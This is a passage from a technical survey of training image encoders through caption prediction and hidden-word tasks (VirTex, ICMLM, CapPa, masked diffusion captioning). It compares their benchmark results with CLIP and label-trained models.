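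On ImageNet, VirTex reached 53.8%, close to the 53.6% that the same network reached when trained on a tenth of ImageNet's labels (128,000 images). This comparison favors the other model, which trained on the task being tested. SwAV, an image-only method that had also trained on ImageNet's images, without their labels, scored 72.7% on ImageNet but only 87.9 on PASCAL VOC. PASCAL VOC has 20 common classes, so it separates good encoders poorly, and all 20 are among COCO's 80, which favors a model trained on COCO.

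Semantic density is also only a partial explanation. Going from one caption per image to five raised the PASCAL VOC score from 84.2 to 88.7, but the same number of captions helped more when spread over more images. With about 59,000 captions, VirTex scored 79.4 when each described a different photo and 69.3 when they covered only 12,000 photos, with five captions each. Five annotators describing the same photo presumably repeat most of the content words.

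COCO's photos might also be richer than ImageNet's, regardless of their captions. They contain on average 2.9 object classes and 5.7 individual objects, while most ImageNet photos show one object. As a control, Desai and Johnson cut the objects out of COCO's photos to make 860,000 single-object images and trained a ResNet-50 to classify them. It scored 79.1 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 88.7 for VirTex. They concluded that multi-object scenes do not entirely explain VirTex's result. But cropping also removes the background and leaves many small images, which may lower the control's score. The model trained on class labels for the uncropped photos is a closer comparison, and its score of 86.2 is 2.5 points below VirTex's. Most of VirTex's advantage over the cropped control on PASCAL VOC therefore comes with whole photos rather than with captions.

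VirTex's features also performed well when Desai and Johnson fine-tuned them on four tasks. These included detection, which means drawing a box around each object, and segmentation, which means tracing its outline. Both are scored by average precision. LVIS labels COCO's photographs with 1,203 object categories, many of them rare.

| Pretraining | Images | COCO segmentation | LVIS segmentation | PASCAL VOC detection | iNaturalist accuracy |
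|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 33.7 | 17.4 | 33.8 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet labels | 1.28 million | 37.2 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| a tenth of ImageNet's labels | 128,000 | 34.7 | 17.5 | 42.6 | 60.2 |
| MoCo on ImageNet | 1.28 million | 36.9 | 22.8 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| MoCo on COCO | 118,000 | 35.0 | 20.7 | 47.6 | 60.5 |
| VirTex | 118,000 | 36.9 | 23.0 | 55.3 | 63.4 |

VirTex came close to the ImageNet-pretrained models on every task and clearly beat those pretrained on a similar number of images. PASCAL VOC detection gives the strongest evidence, because the two segmentation tasks reuse photos from VirTex's pretraining. MoCo pretrained on COCO had the same advantage and still did worse, so this overlap can't account for the whole difference.

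### Words, word order and direction

Desai and Johnson trained versions of VirTex on simpler text tasks to find out which part of captioning produced these features. The exact scores are in the VirTex model zoo, the project's page of released models.

| Text task | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| captioning in both directions | 88.7 | 53.8 |
| forward captioning only | 88.6 | 50.8 |
| predicting which tokens occur, in no order | 88.8 | 48.6 |
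| predicting which of 80 object classes occur | 86.2 | 46.2 |

The third and fourth versions have no decoder. A single linear layer on the image features predicts a set of words or object labels. Predicting caption words instead of the 80 labels raised the scores by 2.6 and 2.4 points. This is the best-controlled evidence that semantic density helps, because the images and the form of the task stay the same while the words carry more content than the labels.

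The evidence for modelling whole sentences is weaker. Desai and Johnson write that forward and bidirectional captioning both beat the prediction of unordered tokens, but on PASCAL VOC the three scores are within 0.2 points of each other and unordered prediction is nominally the best. These three differ clearly only on ImageNet, where forward captioning scores 2.2 points higher than unordered prediction and adding a backward decoder gains another 3.0. A version trained to fill in hidden words scored lower than both kinds of captioning on both tests.

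The 3.0 points may not come from the change of direction, because removing the backward decoder also halves the text side and the number of predictions per caption. Tschannen and colleagues controlled for this in their study of captioning on web data by keeping a single decoder and reversing each caption with a probability of one half, which left the model's size and computation unchanged. After 900 million training examples, the model trained with reversals scored 49.2% on ImageNet with ten labelled images per class, compared with 49.7% for the ordinary model. The reversals also lowered the scores on pet breeds (from 72.6% to 71.7%) and car models (from 74.7% to 73.0%), and made no real difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

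This removes most of the evidence that direction itself matters. Decoder size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because in a narrower version of VirTex, with 1,024 numbers per token, giving each decoder a second layer raised the ImageNet score by only 0.6 points. The most likely remaining cause is the second set of predictions, which gives the image encoder more to learn from each time it processes a photo. However, the two experiments differ in encoder, probe and data, and nobody has run the controlled version on COCO. VirTex trained on each caption a couple of hundred times, and predicting captions in a second direction may help more there than on a billion web pairs.

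Tschannen and colleagues dealt with the weak signal from late words differently. For most training examples, their model predicts all the words at once from the image alone, which is a form of text-unmasking.

### Should the decoder already know the language?

VirTex's decoders start from random weights, so the model learns English and vision together from the same captions. A decoder pretrained on English text might reduce the learning needed, since the image encoder could supply only what the words don't. Tschannen and colleagues tested this idea by training a ViT-B/16 image encoder with T5, a pretrained language model, as the decoder. They froze T5's weights except in the cross-attention layers, which have to learn to use image features.

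Holding T5's language-only weights fixed produced worse image features than training a decoder of the same depth from scratch. Ten-shot accuracy fell from 48.7% to 42.8% on ImageNet and from 73.8% to 62.3% on car models. When the researchers trained those T5 weights too, ImageNet accuracy recovered to 48.6%, no better than training from scratch. The more freely the decoder could move away from its language-only weights, the better the image encoder became. This may be because an image encoder must fit its features to a fixed decoder, while a trainable decoder can also adapt to the encoder.

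Sariyildiz and colleagues found that adding layers or attention heads to the text side of ICMLM improved its prediction of hidden words but lowered the scores of its image features. They suggest that the larger text side took over some of the work of capturing the caption's meaning. Desai and Johnson did not see this trade-off in VirTex within the range they tried. Widening its decoders from 512 to 2,048 numbers per token raised the ImageNet score from 51.8% to 53.8%, and going from one layer to four at a fixed width added 0.7 points.

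Frozen language models have since proved useful for refining an encoder that is already trained. *UltraViT* (Maniadis Metaxas, Bulat and colleagues, 2026) first trains a small encoder to reproduce the region features of a stronger one, then trains it through frozen language models of several sizes. The paper reports better results inside a multimodal language model than with contrastive or image-only pretraining. The encoder already had good features before the second stage, and the frozen decoders had already learned to accept images. Neither was true in the T5 experiment, so the two results don't conflict. Training through a frozen decoder seems to be a poor way to train an encoder from scratch, but a usable way to refine one that will later feed a language model.

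Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, applied the frozen-decoder approach to a dataset even smaller than COCO, with 11,788 photos of 200 bird species and ten captions per photo. They started from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained one copy on species labels and another on captions, through a mostly frozen GPT-2. They then fine-tuned both to classify species. Training on captions did not improve accuracy. But maps of which image regions influenced the classification showed that the caption-trained copy relied more on annotated body parts, such as the beak and wings, and less on the background. The captions describe the bird's appearance but not its species or surroundings, so the copy may have learned to focus on the features they describe.

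### How VirTex compares with later models

*LocTex* (2021) trained a model on captions linked to the image regions they describe. With 118,000 images and one such caption per image, the model scored 88.4 on PASCAL VOC. VirTex scored 84.2 with one ordinary caption per image and 88.7 with five. With 809,000 images, LocTex scored 92.6.

Training VirTex on more data did not improve its results at first. *RedCaps* (2021) trained an updated version, with six-layer decoders and three times as many image presentations, on 12 million image-text pairs from Reddit. It scored 87.5 on PASCAL VOC and 53.4% on ImageNet, no better than the original, which was trained on a hundredth as many images. Either the looser web captions cancelled the benefit of the larger dataset, or a ResNet-50 tested with a linear probe could gain little more from captioning.

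Later captioning models scored well above VirTex's 53.8% on the ImageNet linear probe. Feng and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 with left-to-right captioning and no backward decoder on 10 million web images whose captions a language model had rewritten, and reached 69.5%. The same design reached 64.7% when trained on 12 million images with their original web text. These models used both a newer encoder and larger datasets than VirTex, so the gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

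VirTex's central idea, that predicting captions is enough to train an image encoder, has held up better than its scores. *OpenVision 2* (2025) trained its encoders with the caption loss alone, at web scale. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) also drops the separate decoder, so a single Transformer processes the image and predicts the words.

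## Training by filling in hidden words of a caption

A captioning model predicts every word of a caption, including "on" and "a", and sees more of the text with each prediction. In text-unmasking, the designer can choose which words to hide and how much of the caption stays visible. Sariyildiz and colleagues focused on which words to hide in ICMLM (image-conditioned masked language modeling), while most later work has focused on how much text stays visible.

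### Predicting tags from captions

Sariyildiz and colleagues started with a simpler task that hides the caption completely. A language parser picks out the nouns, adjectives and verbs in all the captions, and the most frequent ones become tags. The image encoder, with a small classifier on top, then learns to predict a photo's tags from the photo alone. If a photo's captions contain the tags "dog" and "beach", each gets a target of one half. With $K$ tags, and $y_k$ as the target for tag $k$, the loss for a photo $I$ is

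$$\ell_{\text{tp}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p(k \mid I)$$

The linear-probe scores below are for ResNet-50s trained on COCO.

| Tags | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 object labels from COCO's annotators | 80.2 | 34.0 |
| 5,000 nouns from captions | 81.8 | 43.9 |
| 5,000 nouns and adjectives | 82.3 | 44.5 |
| 5,000 nouns, adjectives and verbs | 82.6 | 43.9 |

Training on caption words instead of COCO's 80 labels added about ten points on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes require finer distinctions, and about two points on PASCAL VOC. In VirTex's version of this comparison, the gain on ImageNet was only 2.4 points. The 80-label model scored 34.0% on ImageNet here and 46.2% in VirTex, although both studies trained a ResNet-50 on the same photos and labels. They used different training schedules and fitted their probes differently, and these choices evidently affect scores as much as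 many changes of objective do.

Tag prediction ignores how the words of a caption fit together. To use whole sentences, Sariyildiz and colleagues had BERT turn each caption into one vector, sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters, and trained the image encoder to predict the cluster. The encoder was VGG16, an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. Predicting clusters scored lower than predicting tags on PASCAL VOC after training on COCO (77.2 against 79.4) but higher after training on Visual Genome (81.3 against 80.1). They concluded that a single vector per caption may lose the details of individual words, so they turned to hiding one word at a time.

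*Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2024) returns to tag prediction, using web data. It treats every word piece in a caption as a class label and gives more weight to pieces that occur in few captions. It keeps a softmax loss like the one above, because other losses for images with several labels assume precise and complete labels, which web text does not provide.

### How ICMLM hides and predicts a word

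Each ICMLM training item consists of a photo, one of its captions and one hidden word from the list of frequent nouns, adjectives and verbs. "A dog on a beach" becomes "a ___ on a beach" in one item and "a dog on a ___" in another, but "on" is never hidden because the list has no prepositions. A caption with three listed words yields three items, and about 100,000 photos produce between 2.5 and 13 million items.

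BERT, with its weights frozen, processes the caption with a special marker in place of the hidden word and produces one vector per token. The image encoder produces a grid of region vectors, and a small trainable module combines them with the text to predict the hidden word. Sariyildiz and colleagues designed two such modules, which differ in what the text can contribute to the prediction.

In the tfm variant, named after the Transformer, a learned matrix converts the region vectors to the same length as BERT's token vectors. One Transformer layer then processes all the vectors together, so the hidden word's vector can include information from any region and any other word. BERT's output layer turns that vector into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. This design does not determine how much of the answer has to come from the photo.

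In the att-fc variant, the text can influence only where the model looks. The module first computes a matching score $S_{ij}$ between each region $i$ and each token $j$. It then combines the scores into one weight per region and averages the region vectors $x_i$ with those weights:

$$s_i = \log\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{S_{ij}},\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{r} e^{s_r}},\qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

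The first formula is a soft maximum, so a region gets a high score if it matches any one token strongly, and vague words such as "about" contribute little. A small fully connected network (the "fc" in the name) processes the average $\hat{x}$, and the model compares the result with BERT's vector for each word in the vocabulary. For "a ___ on a beach", the model can use the caption to put more weight on the dog's region, but it has to get the word "dog" from the vectors in that region.

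Both variants add the tag loss to the hidden-word loss:

$$\ell_{\text{icmlm}} = -\log p(w \mid I, \text{rest of the caption}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{tp}}$$

Here $w$ is the hidden word. The tag loss trains the encoder to represent the photo as a whole, while the hidden-word loss trains it to represent particular objects and places. Sariyildiz and colleagues tried 0, 0.1 and 1 for $\lambda$ and chose 1 for VGG16 and 0.1 for ResNet-50.

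At the start of training, the att-fc module's weights are nearly the same for every region, and its corrections to the image encoder are mostly noise. With VGG16, Sariyildiz and colleagues therefore froze the image encoder for the first 50,000 steps while training the attention module. In the trained model, the weights concentrate on the right regions for words such as "banana", "mirror" and "striped". They are less reliable for words without a clear appearance, such as "middle" and "open".

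### Better at the words, worse at the images

Comparing the two variants directly tests whether a model that fills in words better also learns better features. The table's "words" columns give the percentage of hidden nouns and adjectives that each model predicted correctly, and the other columns give PASCAL VOC scores for the features of its VGG16 encoder.

| Model | COCO: words | COCO: PASCAL VOC | Visual Genome: words | Visual Genome: PASCAL VOC |
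|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone, without the photo | 25.7 | – | 17.4 | – |
| ICMLM, tfm variant | 70.3 | 77.5 | 49.7 | 80.5 |
| ICMLM, att-fc variant | 59.4 | 82.2 | 41.1 | 83.1 |

The tfm variant correctly filled in about eleven points more of the hidden words on COCO, but its features scored 4.7 points lower. Sariyildiz and colleagues had expected this, because the rest of a caption is a strong clue to the missing word, and a module that can use that clue relies less on the image encoder.

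As in captioning, a photo can lower the loss only slightly on a word that the text already makes likely. If the visible text alone gives the hidden word a probability $q$, the photo can lower the loss for that word by at most $-\log q$. In the COCO caption "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard", a language model might give "surfboard" a probability of 0.8 without the photo, so the image encoder could lower the loss by at most 0.22. If "giant" were hidden instead, the text might give it a probability of only 0.03, and the limit would be 3.5. These probabilities are invented, but BERT correctly predicts 25.7% of the hidden words on COCO from the text alone. The tfm variant can probably predict more of them this way, because its trainable layer can learn the common wording of COCO's captions, which BERT was never trained on.

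The two variants also differ in architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of visible text. The explanation is more plausible, though, because the earlier finding that a larger text side weakens ICMLM's image features did not hold equally for both. Sariyildiz and colleagues added a second layer to each variant's module, using ResNet-50 and no tag loss. In tfm, where the added layer could process text, the share of hidden words filled in correctly rose from 65.2% to 66.7%, but the ImageNet score fell from 50.6% to 46.6%. In att-fc, where the added layer processed only image features, both scores rose, from 58.5% to 59.5% on hidden words and from 47.2% to 48.1% on ImageNet. On PASCAL VOC, both variants lost less than one point.

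### The order flips on ImageNet

With ResNet-50 and the full loss, the advantage of the att-fc variant almost disappears on PASCAL VOC and reverses on ImageNet.

| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| tags from COCO captions | 82.6 | 43.9 |
| ICMLM on COCO, tfm variant | 87.3 | 51.9 |
| ICMLM on COCO, att-fc variant | 87.5 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 87.9 | 74.7 |

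Sariyildiz and colleagues suggest that the att-fc variant specialises too much in the concepts named in its training captions. That would help on PASCAL VOC, whose classes are all in COCO, but not on ImageNet, where most classes are not.

Their VGG16 results fit this explanation. When they probed the last three convolutional layers of encoders trained on Visual Genome, the att-fc variant scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 47.8% on ImageNet, compared with 52.4%, 52.2% and 51.1% for the tfm variant. The two variants differ little until the last layer, which is closest to the word-prediction task and so most likely to specialise in it. On a test of 200 bird species, some of them absent from the classifier's training data, the att-fc variant's last layer scored 10.9%, below tag prediction (11.5%) and the tfm variant (13.7%).

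Text leakage, in which the visible words reveal the hidden ones, is therefore only one influence on the features. It may explain the large gap on PASCAL VOC with VGG16, but it does not predict which variant transfers better to unfamiliar classes.

ICMLM's gains over tag prediction, about five points on PASCAL VOC and four to eight on ImageNet, combine the effect of hiding words with that of about twenty times more training. The tag-prediction model had trained on 12.8 million images. Both ICMLM variants with ResNet-50 started from its weights and trained on another 256 million items (500,000 steps of 512).

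### How much of the caption to hide

ICMLM hides one word and shows all the others. BERT's original training hides a random 15% of tokens, and Desai and Johnson hid the same share in a version of VirTex whose single decoder uses the visible words on both sides of a gap. This version's features scored 86.4 on PASCAL VOC and 46.7% on ImageNet, according to the VirTex model zoo. These scores are clearly below those of VirTex's captioning models and within half a point of those of the model trained on 80 object labels.

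Desai and Johnson blame the small number of predictions per caption. Hiding 15% of a ten-token caption gives an average of 1.5 predictions, while captioning in both directions gives 22, counting the start and end markers. They tracked PASCAL VOC scores during training and found that the hidden-word model improved more slowly. They thought it might overtake captioning with longer training, but lacked the computing resources to test this.

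Text leakage would also slow learning. With 85% of the caption visible, the model can often predict a hidden word from the text alone, and random selection will often hide words like "a" or "on" that the photo does not help predict. The experiment does not show which cause matters more.

Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested a larger set of masking rates in *Conceptual 12M*, which introduced a dataset of 12 million images with their web alt-text. In their hidden-word tasks, the model receives image features and a partly hidden caption and must produce the missing text. One task hides scattered words, and the other hides one continuous stretch. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model to write COCO captions and tested it on nocaps, a captioning benchmark with many kinds of objects that COCO lacks. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption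 matches captions written by people.

| Share of words hidden | Scattered words | One continuous stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| 20% | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 80% | 88.5 | 86.2 |

Ordinary captioning, which shows the model no caption at the input, scored 87.4. Hiding about 20% of the words, as most image-text models of the time did, scored clearly lower. Changpinyo and colleagues attribute this to the models relying too much on text, which harms what they learn about images.

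The test favours captioning, because the model has to write a full caption with no words supplied, and a model that always saw 80% or 90% of the caption in pretraining never had to do this. But that mismatch would affect familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. On images with objects from COCO, the model pretrained with a scattered 10% of the words hidden scored 11.9 points lower than the captioning model. On images with only unfamiliar objects, it scored 33.7 points lower. Fine-tuning on COCO can teach a model about COCO's objects, but it has to learn the others during pretraining, so the larger gap suggests that the model learned less about how things look.

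The result is still only indirect evidence about image encoders, because Changpinyo and colleagues computed the image features in advance with frozen pretrained networks. Only the Transformer layers on top learned from the captions.

### Hiding every word

If visible text weakens the signal, the obvious remedy is to hide all of it. Tschannen and colleagues did this in CapPa, a captioning model that alternates between ordinary captioning and parallel prediction. For parallel prediction, they replace every input token of the decoder with the same mask marker and let all positions exchange information. The decoder then predicts the whole caption in one pass, with the loss

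$$L_{\text{parallel}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t \mid I)$$

where $c_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula resembles tag prediction, but the model has to put each word in its place, so "a dog on a beach" and "a beach with a dog" are different targets. The change adds no computation, because the decoder and the loss keep their form.

Parallel prediction makes the photo more useful for predicting late words, such as "ocean" in the longer caption "a dog on a beach next to the ocean". In ordinary captioning, the preceding words made "ocean" so likely that the photo reduced the loss by only 0.45. In parallel prediction, the model doesn't see those words, so without the photo it could do little better than give "ocean" its overall frequency as a ninth word, say 0.002. With the photo, it might give "ocean" a probability of 0.10, which reduces the loss by 3.9, about nine times as much. The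 remaining loss is also larger because the model cannot know how the annotator will phrase the caption, but that part has little to do with the photo.

Tschannen and colleagues use parallel prediction for a random 75% of training examples and ordinary captioning for the rest. This share gave the most even improvement across their test datasets. After 900 million training examples, the mixture raised accuracy with ten labelled images per class by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 3.6 on pet breeds and 3.8 on car models. After nine billion, the ImageNet gain was 1.9 points. Parallel prediction mainly helped the encoder separate classes. When the researchers trained a new decoder on the frozen features, accuracy at answering questions about text in images stayed at 62.2%, and accuracy at general questions about images rose by only 0.1 points.

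They tested several ways of mixing the two tasks. Giving each task its own three-layer decoder, instead of sharing one six-layer decoder, lowered most scores. Alternating the tasks between batches worked much worse than mixing them within each batch. Hiding only some of the tokens, as BERT does, did not improve the image encoder, probably because ordinary captioning already involves predicting words from partial text. On average, about half of a caption's other words come before the word being predicted.

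Later models keep parallel prediction but use it less. *LocCa* (2024), which trains an encoder on captions and object locations, applies it to 50% of its captioning examples. *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies it to 25%. Both papers give the same reason as Tschannen and colleagues, that parallel prediction stops the model from relying on the preceding words.

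### Varying the share of hidden words

Feng and colleagues looked for a rule that would make it unnecessary to choose a masking rate. They adapted masked diffusion language models, which learn to restore text from any degree of hiding and can write a sentence by starting with every word hidden and revealing one at a time. In masked diffusion captioning, each training step draws a rate $t$ at random for each caption, hides each token with probability $t$, and trains a decoder to recover the hidden tokens from the region vectors and the visible words on either side. The loss is

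$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(c_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, I)\right]$$

A caption of $N$ tokens has about $tN$ hidden ones, so the factor $1/t$ gives captions with few hidden tokens the same expected weight as captions with many. Training without this factor lowered the ImageNet linear-probe score from 54.8% to 54.0% with web alt-text, and from 60.7% to 59.5% with longer captions that a language model had rewritten.

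A word's position has no effect on how much text the model sees when predicting it, which removes the imbalance between early and late words in captioning. The range of $t$ still has to be chosen, and Feng and colleagues compared four ranges on Conceptual Captions.

| Range of the masking rate | ImageNet linear probe |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 29.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 36.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 38.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39.2 |

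The full range of masking rates did worst, partly because many of these captions are very short and the training loss became unstable at low rates. The other three ranges are equally wide, and the score rises as the range shifts towards hiding more words. Feng and colleagues adopted the highest range, which hides at least half of a caption on average.

Feng and colleagues also trained models with fixed masking rates. With 15% of words hidden, the model could often recover a word from its neighbours, and the features were weak. Hiding every word in every example was also worse than the varied rate. They argue that the model then has to learn vision and the structure of language at once, with no words to help, which slows learning. Fixed rates in between came close to the varied rate, but the best one had to be found separately for each dataset.

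This result seems to conflict with CapPa, where hiding all the words helped and hiding only some did not. But CapPa's decoder also does ordinary captioning on a quarter of its examples, where it can learn how words follow one another. The fully hidden model in Feng and colleagues' test had no such examples. The table below compares the methods for a ten-token caption, not counting start and end markers. The last column gives the average share of the other words visible to the model when it predicts a word.

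| Method | Predictions per caption | Other words visible |
|---|---|---|
| ICMLM | 1 | 100% |
| VirTex with 15% hidden | 1.5 | 85% |
| left-to-right captioning | 10 | 50% |
| masked diffusion captioning | 7.5 | 25% |
| CapPa's mixture | 10 | 12.5% |
| parallel prediction only | 10 | 0% |

Methods that show the model less of a caption also tend to make more predictions per caption, so comparisons between them rarely separate the two effects. Parallel prediction alone makes the most predictions and shows the least text, but it still did worse than varying the masking rate, so more predictions and less visible text do not always give better results.

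Feng and colleagues compared masked diffusion captioning with contrastive training and left-to-right captioning, using the same image encoders, data and training settings. These are the linear-probe scores on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Training captions | Contrastive | Left-to-right captioning | Masked diffusion captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 million, original web text | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
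| ViT-B/32 | 10 million, rewritten | 53.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 million, original web text | 67.3 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 million, rewritten | 60.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12 million, original web text | 70.1 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 10 million, rewritten | 62.1 | 71.2 | 71.6 |

The choice of captions affected contrastive training much more than it affected either method of predicting words. The batch size of 1,024 was small for contrastive training, but doubling it when training on the rewritten captions added less than three points.

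The two word-predicting methods performed similarly. Masked diffusion captioning led on ImageNet in four of the six settings, by at most 1.2 points. Left-to-right captioning led on the average of five classification datasets in five of the six settings, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and on Food101, a dataset of 101 dishes, in all six. Giving every word the same amount of visual supervision, whatever its position, did not produce measurably better features in these experiments.

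Feng and colleagues' experiments are small by current standards. The ImageNet score of their ViT-B/32 kept rising as they enlarged the training set from 5 to 30 million pairs, but Tschannen and colleagues measured the gains from parallel prediction on a billion pairs. Feng and colleagues did not train a model with CapPa's mixture, so it is not known whether a varied masking rate can match it at either scale.

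## The three kinds of model compared on the same tests

Feng and colleagues trained every model in their comparison themselves so that each objective had the same data, whereas Devillers and colleagues (2021) used existing models and could not control the training data. To find out why CLIP transfers so well, Devillers and colleagues ran the same tests on CLIP, VirTex, ICMLM and models trained without any text. Linking pictures to the meanings of words (semantic grounding) might give an image encoder features that generalise better, or CLIP's results might come from something else, such as its 400 million training pairs.

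### The models and the tests

All the image encoders were ResNet-50s, so size and basic design could explain little of the difference in their results. The comparison also included TSM, a network trained contrastively on video clips, their sound and the words spoken in them.

| Model | Training data | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | matching images and texts |
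| TSM | more than 100 million narrated video clips | matching video, sound and speech |
| VirTex | 118,000 photos, five captions each | captioning |
| ICMLM | 118,000 photos, five captions each | filling in hidden words |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million labelled images | 1,000 categories |
| BiT-M | 14 million labelled images | about 21,000 categories |

The six test datasets were small. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain everyday objects and animals, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. Only CUB has images of ordinary size. The others are 28 or 32 pixels wide, while a ResNet-50 normally takes images 224 pixels wide.

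Devillers and colleagues tested the frozen features with few-shot classification, using one, five or ten images per class, and with a linear probe, which measured transfer when labels were plentiful. They also clustered the images by their features alone and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes. The last test used adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image's pixels chosen to make the model answer wrongly. An encoder that had learned what a dog is, and not just which textures usually go with the label, might resist these attacks better.

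Learning from text gave no advantage on any of these tests. CLIP was the best image-text model overall, but BiT-M led on most tests even though CLIP was trained on about 29 times as many images. Devillers and colleagues concluded that semantic grounding needs more work before it improves vision models.

CLIP's lead over VirTex and ICMLM may come from its larger dataset, but BiT-M beat CLIP with a smaller one. At least on these tests, a ResNet-50 seems to have learned more per image from category labels chosen by people than from web text.

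### Comparing how models arrange the same classes

Two encoders can get the same score with very different features, so Devillers and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to see whether the image-text models had learned something distinctive. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brain recordings with computer models, whose numbers don't correspond to particular neurons.

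The analysis compares distances instead of the features themselves. In a simple version, the researcher averages the vectors of all images in class $a$ to get $\mu_a$, does the same for class $b$, and computes

$$d(a,b)=\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert$$

Some versions also divide the distance by how much images vary within each class, so two classes count as far apart only if their images hardly overlap. Repeating this for every pair of classes gives a list of distances for each model, and the similarity of two models is the correlation between their lists. Here are invented distances for three classes in three models.

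| Pair of classes | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 2 | 0.2 | 7 |
| dog and dogsled | 8 | 0.9 | 3 |
| wolf and dogsled | 9 | 0.8 | 4 |

Models A and B both put the two animals close together and the sled far away. Their distances differ by a factor of ten, but correlation ignores scale, so theirs is still 0.97. Model C puts the dog nearest to the sled it pulls, as an encoder might if it mainly recorded which things appear in the same scenes. Its correlation with model A is −0.93. All three models could still classify perfectly, because each keeps the classes apart. A correlation over only three pairs is often extreme by chance, but this is much less of a problem with 1,000 classes, which give 499,500 pairs.

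Language models can be included in the same analysis because they can also supply one vector per class, computed from its name or description. Devillers and colleagues found that the image-text models sat apart from both the vision models and the language models, although one might expect training on images and text to place them between the two.

Training with text may explain why the image-text models differ from the rest, but they also trained on different images. CLIP trained on web images, TSM on video frames, and VirTex and ICMLM on COCO's everyday scenes, while ResNet-50 and BiT-M trained on ImageNet or its larger version. An analysis of finished models can't separate the effects of these two differences.

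Another test suggested that the amount of training data mattered. Devillers and colleagues used the models' visual features in building word embeddings, vectors that stand for words, and compared the distances between the vectors with people's judgements of how alike the words are. The distances matched people's judgements more closely for models trained on larger datasets. The image-text models did not do best as a group, which they should have done if learning from captions brought visual features closer to human meanings.

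### How far the result depends on the tests

Several choices in the study could have lowered CLIP's scores. Devillers and colleagues name the layer they took the vision-only models' features from, but not the one they used for CLIP. Training shapes the vector after CLIP's final projection only to match captions, so the projection may discard details that distinguish two bird species. For their own linear probes of CLIP's ViTs, Radford and colleagues used the vector before this projection.

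Five of the six datasets also consist of tiny images. Radford and colleagues noticed that CLIP does relatively badly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and suspected that this was partly because its training hardly varied the scale of objects. CIFAR images enlarged to 224 pixels are blurry in a way that few of CLIP's training images were.

Radford and colleagues' linear probes can be used to check both points, because they cover 27 datasets and include VirTex, BiT-M and an ordinary ResNet-50 as well as CLIP's version of ResNet-50. Some scores use measures other than accuracy, so the averages are only a rough summary.

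| Test | VirTex | ResNet-50 | BiT-M | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST | 79.8 | 88.2 | 91.7 | 85.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | 83.8 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet | 50.7 | 74.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| bird species (Birdsnap) | 17.0 | 52.7 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
| car models | 22.4 | 49.9 | 59.0 | 78.3 |
| traffic signs | 69.5 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 82.4 |
| sentiment of sentences shown as images | 55.8 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 72.6 |
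| average of all 27 datasets | 59.8 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 75.8 |

The first row covers three datasets that Devillers and colleagues also used, and the ranking is the same as theirs. BiT-M comes first, followed by the ordinary ResNet-50, CLIP and VirTex. Their result therefore did not depend on their code or their choice of layer.

CLIP's results are different on the wider suite of 27 datasets. Its ResNet-50 beats the ordinary one on 20, ties on MNIST and loses on six, including the two CIFAR sets. It beats BiT-M on 16 and loses on 11. The gaps are often large, with CLIP ahead by 19.3 points on car models and BiT-M ahead by 14.5 on birds. Radford and colleagues suspected that gaps like these reflect how many pictures of a subject the training data contain.

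Two of CLIP's biggest wins are on images of text, the sentences in the table and a collection of internet memes. Without these two datasets, CLIP's average lead over BiT-M shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3. So a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million image-text pairs recognises things in pictures about as well as one trained on 14 million labelled images, which is close to what Devillers and colleagues said.

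VirTex does worse on the wide suite than its paper suggests. It matches the ordinary ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, the test behind its best-known result, but trails it by ten points on average, and by much more on birds and cars. COCO's captions use general terms such as "a bird" and "a car", so training on them does little to teach an encoder to distinguish bird species or car models, a weakness that PASCAL VOC's broad classes don't expose.

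### Larger encoders

The small encoder matters more than the small images. Radford and colleagues also probed ViTs trained on the same labelled dataset as BiT-M. The scores, averaged over the 27 datasets, show how the gap changes as encoders grow.

| Encoder | CLIP | Trained on 14 million labelled images | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 6.6 |
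| ViT-L (patches of 14 pixels for CLIP, 16 for the other) | 84.2 | 75.5 | 8.7 |

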